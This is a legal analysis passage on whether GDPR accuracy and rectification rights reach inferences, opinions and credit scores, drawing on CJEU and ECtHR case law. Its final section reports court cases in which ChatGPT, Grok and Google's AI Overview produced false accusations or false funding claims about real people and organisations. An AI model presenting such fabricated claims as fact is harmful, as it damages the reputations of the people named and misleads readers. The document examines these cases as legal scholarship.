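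*Khelili v. Switzerland* (2011), a case from the European Court of Human Rights, shows why it matters whether a record labels an inference as an inference. Police had found business cards on a woman, inferred from them that she was a prostitute, and described her as one in their records. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask what would happen if the records did not show where the description came from. Other agencies would take it for an established fact. A rule requiring the police to record "suspected, because of business cards" would help prevent this mistake, even if they never had to defend the inference.

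Labelling the score an estimate does not help the customer much if the formula is bad, because a bank can still refuse the loan. The word "misleading" in the UK definition of inaccurate data might help her more. A risk of 30% implies that about 30 in 100 customers like her will default. If only 5 in 100 do, the score is arguably misleading about a matter of fact, the default rate among such customers, although the ICO's guidance does not say this.

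### *YS* and *Nowak*

Both sides rely on two CJEU judgments, *YS and M and S* (2014) and *Nowak* (2017), which concern the directive that preceded the GDPR. In *YS*, people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the "minute", a document in which an official advises whether to grant the permit. It contains the applicant's details, such as name, nationality and religion, and a legal analysis that applies the rules to the case. The Dutch authorities had shown applicants these minutes until 2009.

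The CJEU held that the details in the minute were personal data, including those that appeared in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. One of the court's reasons was that an applicant can check whether the official recorded her nationality correctly, but cannot use data protection law to have the analysis checked for accuracy and rectified. Giving her the analysis would serve a different purpose, access to administrative documents. An applicant who thinks the official misapplied the law can challenge the decision in court.

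In *Nowak*, an Irish trainee accountant asked for his marked exam script. Gough Square Chambers' *AG opinion Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* recounts that the accountancy institute refused, and that the Irish regulator dismissed his complaint, reasoning that solutions to hypothetical problems were not personal data. But the CJEU held that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data.

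The CJEU held that the accuracy of personal data depends on the purpose for which they were collected. A candidate therefore cannot have wrong exam answers rectified after the exam, even though the answers are personal data. An exam is supposed to show what the candidate knew, and wrong answers show that, so they are accurate data about him. The data would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost some of the pages, or kept comments that did not correctly record the examiner's evaluation.

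The example about the comments concerns whether the record matches what the examiner thought, not whether the examiner was right. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had been more explicit, writing that the comments would not need correction even if the evaluation in them were "not objectively justified", because their purpose is to record the examiner's opinion. The court neither repeated nor contradicted that statement.

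*Nowak* clearly helps the customer if the credit agency has put somebody else's score in her file. Its implications for a score produced by a bad formula are less clear, because they depend on what the score is for. Banks buy scores to find out how likely customers are to repay, and a score from a formula that predicts repayment badly is unsuitable for that purpose. The purpose test that protected the examiner's comments could therefore count against the agency. If the score's purpose were instead to record the agency's opinion of the customer, it would be accurate as long as the agency held that opinion.

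### "Economy class" personal data

Wachter and Mittelstadt see these judgments as bad for people who want to challenge inferences. They find a consistent position from *Bavarian Lager*, a 2010 case about access to EU documents, through *YS* to *Nowak*. In their reading, data protection law lets people check the information that goes into an assessment but is not meant to ensure that the assessment or the resulting decision is right. A person who thinks either is wrong has to use whatever other procedure exists, such as an appeal against an exam result.

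Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the private sector often has no procedure for challenging an assessment. Nowak could challenge his mark through the institute, and the Dutch applicants could go to court. A customer who gets a poor credit score may have no way to challenge it, because companies are largely free to assess people as they like unless a particular law, such as anti-discrimination law, stops them. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over other personal data, and they think the right to rectification is among the most affected.

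They describe the law in order to criticise it, not to support the facts-only position, and they do not regard it as settled. They accept that the CJEU could one day allow people to rectify an inference, because it interprets rights in light of their purpose. They think this is less likely when the person has asked for the assessment, as a loan applicant has, because the lender can then invoke its freedom of contract and perhaps its freedom of expression.

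Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right to reasonable inferences, which would apply to high-risk inferences. An inference would count as high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

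The credit agency would have to show that its formula predicts default, and the formula that marks down people who move would fail that test. The agency would also have to justify its choice of data. If it used her friends' payment records and these did predict whether she would repay, her score could be statistically sound and still unreasonable. The requirement to justify the data goes beyond accuracy on any reading of the word. The proposal's requirement that methods be reliable would be largely unnecessary if Article 5(1)(d) already covers the quality of an inference.

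The Working Party's 2018 guidelines on profiling, which the EDPB has endorsed, suggest that the accuracy rule covers inferences. Under the guidelines, the right to rectification applies to both the "input personal data" used to create a profile and the "output data", meaning the profile itself or the score. This directly contradicts the view that the rule covers only inputs. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge the conflict but point out that the CJEU's judgments are binding and the guidelines are not.

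Under the guidelines, the right to correct "output data" is narrower in practice than the phrase suggests. In one example, a computer at a doctor's surgery places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The Working Party wrote that this profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never gets heart disease, because it only states that he is more likely to get it. He can still add a statement, for instance with the results of a more advanced test. So the customer who repays her loan has not proved that a 30% risk was wrong. She could try to show that the agency overlooked relevant information about her, and ask the agency to add it.

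### Whether an opinion can be more or less accurate

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions and that it should. The GDPR does not define an opinion, so they build a definition from dictionaries, the English law of expert evidence and the philosophy of information. They define an opinion as an assertion about somebody or something that a person or system makes by applying an interpretative framework to facts about that person or thing, which produces new, probable facts.

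On this account, every opinion has two parts: the available facts and the interpretative framework. For the credit score, the facts are the customer's payments, debts and income, and the framework is the formula. The framework may exist only in one person's head, as when a politician concludes from what he knows that a rival collaborated with a former regime. It may also be a shared procedure, such as the legal rules the Dutch officials applied, or a computer program.

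Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a statement that rests on no facts about the person a fiction rather than an opinion. "Fabrication" is a better word when somebody presents the statement as true, since readers will not recognise it as fiction. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius also accept that facts, opinions and falsehoods can be hard to tell apart in practice, particularly when information is passed on many times and its original label is lost.

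They argue that opinions can be inaccurate, starting with the facts on which an opinion is based. The accuracy principle covers these because they are still facts. They quote the ICO's 2019 guidance on credit scores, which already required controllers to ensure that the underlying data was accurate. They and the lawyers who think the principle covers only facts agree that the agency must correct its record of the missed payments.

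The framework is the controversial part. Herbst assumes a sharp line between facts, which can be accurate, and interpretations, which cannot. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that no framework guarantees the truth but some are more reliable than others. People trust a trained doctor's diagnosis more than a layperson's because medical training produces more accurate conclusions. The law relies on this difference too. Pretending to be a doctor is a crime in the UK, and a doctor who does not use professionally accepted methods may be liable for negligence. They give diagnosing broken ribs by smell as an example of a framework that no court would accept.

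The GDPR does not require perfect accuracy even for facts, so one proposed test is whether a framework is "accurate enough" for its context. Where a field already has standards, as medicine does, those standards can inform the answer. Elsewhere, a regulator would have to judge from the circumstances. A credit agency's formula, for example, would breach the accuracy principle if it predicted default too poorly for a decision about a loan.

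The doctor example is a good answer to the claim that interpretation rules out accuracy, but the diagnosis is an uncertain statement about a fact, which an X-ray can check. The example does not show that "she is a good colleague" could be inaccurate, because no similar test exists for that opinion. A reliable method is also different from an accurate result, since a careful doctor can miss a broken rib and a layperson can correctly guess that one is broken. Article 5(1)(d) is about inaccurate data, so a further argument is needed to treat data as inaccurate because someone used a bad method to produce them.

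For predictions, that step is easier to defend. One customer's repayment or default can't show whether her 30% risk score was right, but the agency can count how many of the thousands of past customers with the same score defaulted. The score is right if about 30% did and wrong if only 5% did. This is a fact about the group, and it is the only sense in which a probability can be right or wrong. A lender who wants to rely on the score as information about the customer can hardly object to a test of whether it is informative.

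Dimitrova finds the argument convincing but doubts that the quality of processing frameworks is always scientifically proven. Her example is the criteria that regulators and officials set for profiling travellers as security or migration risks. If hardly any of the people a system flags turn out to be dangerous, there may be too few results to test it against. Credit scoring is easier to test because lenders find out every month who has paid.

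Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argue that the principle should cover opinions because it is meant to protect people from being judged on a false picture of them, and others often judge people on the basis of opinions. A lender may refuse someone a mortgage because of a poor credit score, and a landlord may use the score to decide whether she is a reliable tenant. If the score is wrong, it makes little difference to her whether the mistake was in the payment record or in the formula.

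Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the objection that the rule would be redundant. Insurers and lenders lose money if their predictions are wrong, so they will try to be accurate anyway, and fields such as biomedical research have accuracy rules of their own. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius answer that an unnecessary duty does no harm, and that these incentives and rules exist only in some contexts. The first point overlooks the money spent on complying with duties, even those that achieve nothing. The second is stronger, because a lender cares about its losses across all customers and can make a good profit with a formula that is badly wrong about a small group of them.

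Another objection is that a duty of accuracy would restrict free speech, especially political speech. In *Kubaszewski v. Poland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights protected a local councillor who had accused fellow councillors of money laundering, because politicians must be able to make harsh and possibly mistaken accusations in public debate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that a strict accuracy rule would be a problem in such a case. But they argue that the required accuracy depends on the context and on the rights of everyone involved, so an opinion in a political debate can have a wide margin of error.

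This avoids the conflict but provides less certainty. A councillor would have to trust a data protection regulator to set the margin generously, whereas under a rule that exempts opinions he would know in advance that he was safe. Article 85, the GDPR's provision on freedom of expression, reduces the problem, because a politician has a much stronger claim to its protection than a credit agency that sells confidential scores to banks.

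### The scope of the right to rectification

The duty in Article 5(1)(d) and the right in Article 16 both concern inaccurate personal data, so it would be odd if "inaccurate" meant something different in each. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, argue that Article 16 covers all personal data, including predictions and guesses about a person's emotions. The text does not distinguish between facts, inputs and outputs, and they find no sign in the preparatory documents that the legislature wanted it to. They also rely on the 2018 guidelines and on the CJEU's habit of interpreting people's rights according to their purpose.

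They accept a few narrow exceptions to the right to rectification in Article 16. Under *Nowak*, a candidate cannot correct exam answers afterwards, and under *YS*, an applicant cannot rewrite an official's legal analysis. Nor can anyone use the right to change a value judgment, since that would force the controller to adopt a different opinion and so interfere with its freedom of expression. They think the right covers all other opinions and assessments. They consider Wachter and Mittelstadt wrong to derive a general exclusion of inferences from *Nowak* and *YS*, because both decisions depended on their context.

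How narrow an exception for value judgments is depends on what counts as a value judgment, and European courts have their own tests for that. If "high-risk borrower" is a value judgment, the exception removes much of what Häuselmann and Custers include. They would presumably call it an assessment that falls under Article 16, but they concede that value judgments, assessments, opinions and facts are hard to tell apart in practice.

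Häuselmann and Custers also think it premature to call a machine's output an opinion, because AI systems lack common sense and legal personality, and critics have called them clueless about cause and effect. They question whether a company can invoke freedom of expression for inferences that a machine generates. They add that if people can have human opinions about themselves rectified, the same must apply to assessments by machines.

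Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, treat almost everything an algorithm concludes about a person as an opinion, except results that are logically certain, such as an age calculated from a date of birth. For credit scores the disagreement is mostly about words, because both pairs of authors would apply the accuracy rule to them. The argument that computers have no opinions also overlooks the agency, which chooses the formula and sells the results under its own name, so the score could be the agency's opinion. Whether a statement counts as an opinion matters more for chatbot text, which may not be based on any facts about the person.

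Even if Article 16 applies to the score, someone has to decide what the correct score would be. Häuselmann and Custers say it could be either the result of a correct calculation with accurate data or a fair assessment in which the customer recognises herself. They leave the choice open and call for more joint research by lawyers and computer scientists, but they say an agency need not change an accurate score just because the customer dislikes it.

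The text of the GDPR seems closer to the view that a score is accurate if it is calculated correctly, provided that the formula is good enough for its purpose. Otherwise a score correctly calculated with a useless formula would count as accurate. A customer can reasonably want a score in which she recognises herself, but people can fail to recognise themselves in accurate information, and fairness is a separate principle under Article 5(1)(a).

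In *Tell me something new* (2024), Custers and Vrabec give a less serious example of the same difficulty. A company infers a woman's taste in music from her online behaviour, using a method that is right 95% of the time but wrong in her case. She can argue that the data are factually incorrect, and the company can reply that they are statistically correct because it used a sound method and recorded the margin of error. Custers and Vrabec find it unclear who would win. They doubt that the right to rectification covers inferred data if Article 16 is read on its wording alone, but Custers, writing with Häuselmann, interprets the article by its purpose and concludes that the right does cover such data.

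The woman should win if the record states that she likes jazz. The data is meant to describe her taste, which she knows better than anyone, and the company's accurate predictions about other people don't justify keeping a known mistake about her. The company has a better case if the record gives a 95% probability, but once she has told it that she dislikes jazz, it has no good reason to keep using the old figure. A credit score is different because a borrower has no such special knowledge of whether she will repay. She may sincerely believe that she will, but many people who defaulted believed the same about themselves.

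In *Getting Data Subject Rights Right*, a submission to the EDPB, Ausloos, Mahieu and Veale suggest a compromise for such disputes. A controller with good reasons to disagree with a correction should keep both versions on file and consider both when it uses the data. Commercial convenience would not be a good reason. They also think someone whom a system has classified as male should be able to correct that. For the credit score, the agency would keep its estimate, add the customer's objection and consider both.

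That would be fairer than ignoring her, but Article 16 as written gives only limited support for it. The article provides for a supplementary statement when data are incomplete, not when the parties disagree about whether the data are accurate. Custers and Vrabec also point out that companies usually store such statements apart from the data their software analyses, and that Article 16 does not require companies to include the statements in later analyses. The customer's objection could therefore stay on file for years without affecting her scores.

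### Credit scores before the CJEU

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a CJEU case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sent it her credit score. SCHUFA would not tell her exactly how it had calculated the score. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe mentioned in his opinion that people can invoke the right to rectification if the data used for the scoring prove inaccurate. Häuselmann and Custers read this as limiting the right to the inputs, so that a customer could have a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected but not the score.

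Pikamäe may not have meant to limit the right to rectification. The case was about Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and he did not need to decide how far Article 16 goes. He named one situation in which rectification is available but did not say it was the only one. Häuselmann and Custers themselves call the limitation implicit. They also write that the court was right not to follow him, but the court did not rule on rectification, so its judgment supports neither side.

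In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that producing the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Where the law permits such decisions, it requires safeguards. The court referred to recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the preamble, which says the controller should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies. These measures apply to the formula as well as the payment record. This part of the judgment is the best support in the court's case law for a duty to score people by sound methods, though it comes from the rules on automated decisions rather than from Article 5(1)(d).

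The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, also bears on the question. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by a credit agency. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to her data. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

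This weakens one part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's account. They concluded from *YS* that data protection law does not let people see the reasoning behind an assessment, but for automated decisions people now largely can. The court said the explanation should enable the woman to contest the decision, which would make little sense if data protection law never let anyone dispute an assessment. But the right to contest comes from Article 22, which applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not help someone whose profile affects only the advertisements she sees.

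In *Deldits*, decided on 13 March 2025, the Hungarian authorities had recorded a refugee as female, and he asked them to change the entry to male. The CJEU held that Article 16 requires a public authority to rectify an inaccurate entry about a person's gender identity. Citing *Nowak*, it repeated that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. If the purpose of the register was to identify him, the entry had to refer to the gender identity he lived in, not the one assigned at birth. The ruling supports people who want to correct an attribute that others have ascribed to them, such as the "male" label in Ausloos and colleagues' example. It is less useful against a credit score, because the court treated the entry as something that could be right or wrong and did not have to consider a prediction.

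Both rulings fit the wider view of accuracy better than the facts-only one, but neither decides whether a score can itself be inaccurate. The text of the GDPR also supports the wider view better, since it applies the accuracy principle to personal data without exempting opinions. This most likely means that the refused customer can have the record of missed payments corrected and the score recalculated, and that she has a reasonable case against a formula that does not predict default. If the data are right and the formula is sound, she would have no claim under the accuracy principle, even if she never misses a payment.

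## How courts separate statements of fact from value judgments

Häuselmann and Custers would exclude value judgments from the right to rectification, which requires a way to recognise them. The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) developed a test for this in free-speech cases. The court sits in Strasbourg, is separate from the CJEU, and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. It had to decide when a state may punish somebody for what they said about another person, which is a different problem from deciding whether a record is accurate.

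### The test in *Lingens* and *Morice*

In October 1975 the Austrian journalist Peter Michael Lingens wrote two magazine articles about the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. Simon Wiesenthal, who tracked down Nazi criminals, had revealed the Nazi past of Friedrich Peter, whose party had seemed a possible coalition partner for Kreisky's. Kreisky defended Peter and accused Wiesenthal of "mafia methods". Lingens called Kreisky's behaviour immoral and undignified, and wrote of "the basest opportunism".

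The Austrian courts fined Lingens 15,000 schillings for defamation. Under the criminal code, he could escape conviction only by proving that his statements were true. The courts accepted that people could assess Kreisky's behaviour in different ways and that nobody could prove one assessment right, but they still convicted Lingens because he had not proved his assessment.

In *Lingens v Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that Lingens's conviction breached Article 10. The court reasoned that facts can be demonstrated, but "the truth of value-judgments is not susceptible of proof". A law that requires people to prove their value judgments therefore demands the impossible and interferes with the freedom to hold opinions. The court also noted that nobody disputed the facts on which Lingens had based his criticism, or his good faith.

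In later cases the ECtHR developed that last observation into a requirement. *Morice v France* (2015), a judgment by its 17-judge Grand Chamber, shows how the whole test works. Morice was a lawyer for the widow of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died while working for the justice ministry in Djibouti. The authorities there maintained that his death was suicide. *Le Monde* published Morice's accusation that two French investigating judges had behaved in a way "completely at odds with the principles of impartiality and fairness". The French courts convicted him and fined him 4,000 euros. They required "flawless and complete" evidence for all his allegations.

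The ECtHR first asked whether evidence could prove the statement true. That question is easy to answer for some of Morice's statements, because the judges had either passed on a certain video recording or kept it. It is harder for the accusation of partiality, although one could argue that a judge's bias is a fact that her conduct may reveal.

The court therefore looked at the context and general tone of the remarks. It concluded that they were "more value judgments than pure statements of fact", because they mainly expressed an overall assessment of how the judges had run the investigation. By using the words "more" and "pure", the court treated the distinction as one of degree. It also said that assertions about matters of public interest may count as value judgments because of their context. The same words might therefore be a value judgment in a political argument and a statement of fact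 in a reference book.

Finally, the ECtHR examined whether the value judgment had a sufficient factual basis. After a higher court took the case away from the two judges, their successor found that a video they had recorded at the scene of the death was missing from the file. He then received it in an envelope that bore no sign of a seal and was addressed to one of the two judges. The video came with a friendly handwritten card to her from Djibouti's public prosecutor, which accused the widow's lawyers of "orchestrating their manipulation". Morice had earlier persuaded courts to remove the same judge from another case. The ECtHR found these facts sufficient and held that France had breached Article 10.

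A person who makes a value judgment doesn't have to prove it, but they need true facts that bear on it closely enough, and a court must give them a realistic chance to present those facts. In *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights called a value judgment without a sufficient factual basis "excessive", and a state may be entitled to punish it.

Suppose the lender in the credit example calls the refused borrower "a bad risk" because of three missed payments that were somebody else's. Even if "bad risk" is a value judgment, it has no factual basis. Under the ECtHR's test, this would show only that the lender has a weak claim to freedom of expression, not that the label is inaccurate under Article 5(1)(d). Whether it is inaccurate is part of the dispute over opinions in data protection.

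### Difficult classifications

Under *Lindon*, national courts are primarily responsible for classifying a statement as fact or value judgment. Judges can disagree about the classification even when the statement accuses someone of a crime. In *Oberschlick v Austria* (1991), a journalist had published a criminal information (a formal report alleging an offence) against a politician. The majority of the European Court of Human Rights treated it as a value judgment. One judge dissented on this point because he thought it simply asserted facts, which could be proved and which he considered unfounded.

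The majority's view makes sense when everyone agrees on what the politician did and disputes only how to judge it. It is much less plausible when the accuser has also invented the conduct. "What he said at the rally was incitement" can be a value judgment about a real speech, but it includes a false statement of fact if there was no speech.

A court does not always have to choose between the two categories, because an accusation can fail under both. In *Pfeifer v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights describes an Austrian court's ruling on an article about a man who had written a critical commentary on an author, P. The authorities later charged P. under the law against Nazi activities, and he died before his trial. The article accused the critic of belonging to a "hunting society" that had driven P. to his death. The Austrian court treated this as a statement of fact about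 what had caused the death, and the publisher had offered no proof of it. The court added that even as a value judgment the accusation would be excessive, because it went far beyond what the known facts could support.

German courts apply a similar test but put more emphasis on the audience. In *Resozialisierungsinteresse und Berichterstattung über lange zurückliegende Straftaten* (2025), the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) considers how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand the statement from its wording, context and circumstances. If a statement mixes fact and evaluation, the court treats all of it as opinion when the evaluation dominates the meaning or when separating the two would distort it.

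Many mixed statements are easy to separate. Removing "shamefully" from "he shamefully abandoned his two children" still leaves the factual claim that he abandoned them. "He was never really a father to them" is harder to separate because it is mostly criticism. In February 2026, LG München I (2026) considered a simpler case, in which a politician wrote that someone had again offered him eleventh place on an electoral list although it was known that he no longer wanted to stand. The court classified this as a statement of fact because evidence could settle it, even though part of it concerned what other people knew.

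### *TU and RE v Google*

The distinction entered the CJEU's data protection case law through a dispute about search results. TU ran a group of investment companies, and RE had been his partner and held a senior position in one of them. In 2015 a website published three articles criticising the group's investment model. One included photographs of TU in a luxury car, in a helicopter and in front of a plane. The website's American operator said it worked to prevent fraud, but others had accused it of publishing negative reports about companies and offering to delete them for money.

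Google showed links to articles when users searched for TU's and RE's names. TU and RE asked Google to remove the links from those results, saying the articles contained inaccurate claims and defamatory opinions. Google refused, saying that the articles concerned TU's and RE's professional lives and that it did not know whether anything in them was wrong. The courts in Cologne sided with Google, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the CJEU.

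Article 17(3)(a) of the GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure for freedom of expression and information. In *TU, RE v Google LLC* (2022), the CJEU held that this exception does not apply if more than a minor part of the content proves to be inaccurate. The rights to inform and to be informed do not include a right to spread or receive inaccurate information. If only a detail is wrong, Google can keep the link, because removing it would make the whole article hard to find.

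The CJEU then added that "a distinction must be drawn between factual assertions and value judgements". It gave the ECtHR's reason, that facts can be demonstrated but the truth of value judgments cannot be proved, and cited the paragraph of *Morice* that sets out the test. Under that paragraph, a value judgment also needs a sufficient factual basis, but the CJEU did not repeat this requirement. It also did not explain what should happen to an article whose harsh opinions rest on false facts, although the German court had asked about such value judgments. The sensible answer is to test the factual claims and, if they are false and not minor, remove the link to the whole article, including its opinions.

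This passage gives limited support to a facts-only accuracy rule. The court was interpreting an exception to the right to erasure, and did not define "accurate" in Article 5(1)(d). It also excluded only statements whose truth nobody can prove. An inference such as an income estimate is not a value judgment in this sense if a payslip could disprove it.

#### Who has to prove the error

The German court had suggested that people in TU and RE's position should normally first seek at least a provisional ruling against the publisher. The CJEU rejected this as an unreasonable burden. But it required such people to show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, using the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find in the circumstances.

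The search engine operator must remove the link if the evidence makes the error obvious or if a court has found against the publisher, even provisionally. Otherwise it may refuse, and the person can go to the supervisory authority or to court. Once the operator knows that such proceedings have begun, it must add a warning about them to the search results.

The search engine does not have to investigate. Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella had proposed that it carry out checks when the evidence was inconclusive, if possible by asking the publisher for its side. The CJEU thought this was more than one could reasonably expect of a search engine. It feared that search engines would remove links almost automatically to avoid the work, and that the public would lose access to legitimate criticism.

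It is doubtful whether a chatbot company can rely on the same rule. Google had not written the articles about TU and RE, and deleting the links would have affected a publisher with its own freedom of expression. When a company's own model composes a false statement, there may be no outside publisher to ask or protect. The CJEU based the rule on a search engine's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and those of a chatbot company are different. The concern about excessive removal applies more readily to chatbots, since a company could avoid checking complaints by blocking every answer about the person who complains.

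The rule on manifest inaccuracy is also hard to reconcile with the controller's duty under Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance. The CJEU did not discuss Article 5(2) when it placed the burden of proof on TU and RE. The case also did not concern the right to rectification in Article 16, which has no free-expression exception of its own like the one in Article 17(3)(a). A regulator could therefore confine the rule to requests to remove search results.

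Applying this rule to chatbots would make little difference to the two noyb complaints. Schrems can produce a birth certificate, and Holmen can show that he has no criminal record and that his sons are alive. The rule would matter more to a teacher if a chatbot falsely claimed that parents had complained about her temper. She could ask her school for a letter, but no register records the absence of complaints, and the company might reply that the error is not obvious. The words "reasonably be required" should help her, because she can't be expected to find proof that does not exist. But the rule still requires the inaccuracy to be manifest, so she might have to go to a regulator.

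The case also concerned small preview images of the photographs, which Google displayed without the articles. According to the CJEU's press release, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a search engine must weigh the informative value of these images as they appear in the results. It should take account of any text directly beside them, but not of the original page. A similar approach to chatbots would consider the answer the user sees rather than the web pages from which the model may have learned.

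### From business cards to an occupation

A record can state an inference as plain fact, as the Geneva police files did when they labelled Sabrina Khelili a prostitute. Officers found business cards on her in 1993. Courthouse News' *'Prostitute' Label Was a Civil Rights Violation* gives their text in English as "Nice, pretty woman, late thirties, would like to meet a man" for a drink or an occasional evening out. She always denied being a prostitute, and no court ever convicted her of unlawful prostitution.

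In the European Court of Human Rights case *Affaire Khelili c. Suisse* (2011), the police had entered "prostitute" as Khelili's occupation because of the cards. She discovered in 2003 that the entry was still there. In 2005 the head of the Geneva police ordered the occupation changed to "dressmaker", but "prostitute" remained beside several cases in her file. In 2007 a Swiss court acquitted a man she had accused of defamation and wrote that, according to the police, she was a well-known prostitute.

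Switzerland's highest court distinguished between recording an inference as a fact and recording it as a suspicion. It considered it right to correct a woman's recorded occupation, because nobody had established that she worked as a prostitute. But it allowed police reports to mention that officers had suspected her of it.

The ECtHR accepted in principle that police may keep information about someone who might reoffend, but found the allegation of secret prostitution "very vague and general" (in translation) and unsupported by concrete facts. The police had relied only on the cards. The court also noted that automated files make such information easy to pass on, and that Geneva law required the authorities to prove that their data were accurate. It held that keeping the word "prostitute" in her file for years had breached her right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention, and awarded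 her 15,000 euros.

The court's reasoning resembles the requirement of a factual basis, because it asked what evidence the police had for their conclusion. Labelling the entry as a suspicion would not have supplied the missing evidence. The court did not formally apply the *Lingens* test, since Khelili was not complaining about a restriction on speech.

Article 7 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to ensure that authorities distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. Authorities must also take reasonable steps to avoid passing on inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data. When they share data, they should, as far as possible, add the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate and reliable the data are. If they have sent incorrect data, they must tell the recipient without delay.

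Under these rules, another police force receiving Khelili's file could see that the entry was an officer's assessment and how little evidence supported it. Article 7 does not exempt assessments from the directive's accuracy principle. The GDPR has no equivalent duty to separate facts from assessments, and the directive does not bind a private company such as OpenAI when it runs a public chatbot. But Article 7 shows that the EU legislature regarded data based on assessments as personal data whose reliability matters.

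### Chatbot statements in defamation cases

Defamation courts have had to decide whether readers take a chatbot's statements as facts. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, who hosts a nationally broadcast US radio show about gun rights, of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). A court in the state of Georgia decided that Riehl could not have taken this reply as fact.

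Riehl had good reasons to distrust the answer. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and gave the false summary only after further requests. Riehl knew that the model's training data ended before the lawsuit began, had seen warnings about errors, and had previously received answers he called "flat-out fictional". He worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

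The court dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025. The test under Georgia law is whether a reasonable reader could understand a statement as communicating "actual facts", and the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. She relied on the warnings, his experience and the other signs that something was wrong. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to both the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. The ruling therefore does not establish that a disclaimer would be enough if the reader believed the answer.

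Walters's claim also failed because he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it was at fault under the stricter American standard for public figures, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the American law professor Eric Goldman thinks that a case this weak offers only limited guidance. He adds that if disclaimers alone can defeat liability, such lawsuits are pointless.

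The Georgia court found that Riehl could not reasonably take the accusation against Walters as a serious assertion. It did not classify the accusation as an opinion. Under the *Lingens* test, the sentence would be a statement of fact, because it is easy to check whether a complaint accuses Walters of embezzlement. The court's reasoning is closer to Meyerdierks and Jansen's distinction between factual and fictional appearance than to the distinction between facts and value judgments.

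A German court reached the opposite result about Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 6 August 2025, Grok publicly replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. Grok included the campaigning association Campact, commenting that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

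In September, Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that an average reader would understand from the post that Campact received public funding, and that this was a statement of fact. "High share" is vague, but the claim that the association received federal money at all can be checked. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to substantiate it. xAI had submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the statement as untrue for the purposes of the injunction.

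The court saw no reason to think that users of X would discount the statement because an AI system had written it. In its view, users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The court did not discuss any disclaimer. heise online's *LG Hamburg* independently reported the injunction, which requires xAI to stop Grok from repeating the false claim.

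The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts considered different readers. The reader in the Georgia case was a sceptical journalist who had seen several warnings in a private conversation, while the Hamburg court considered the ordinary reader of a public post, who may never have used Grok. The Hamburg approach is the better guide to how most people would read a short, confident answer, though the order was brief and provisional. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German and aimed at German users. Campact obtained its order within seven weeks of the post, whereas Schrems's data protection complaint was still pending after two and a half years.

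A similar dispute reached Munich in 2026. In January, two related publishing companies found that Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, falsely linked them to fraud and subscription traps in response to searches combining a name with the German word for "scam". The publishers argued that the summary had mixed in information about unrelated companies. One source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business.

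Google argued that it only displayed information from third parties and was therefore liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. This resembles the rule in *TU and RE v Google*. Google also cited customers' complaints about the publishers. According to the court's summary of its defence, Google did not rely on a warning that the overview might be wrong, although the text was labelled "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI). On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) granted most of the injunction and held that Google was responsible for the generated text. The decision suggests that a search company can lose the protection it has for links when it writes its own summary.

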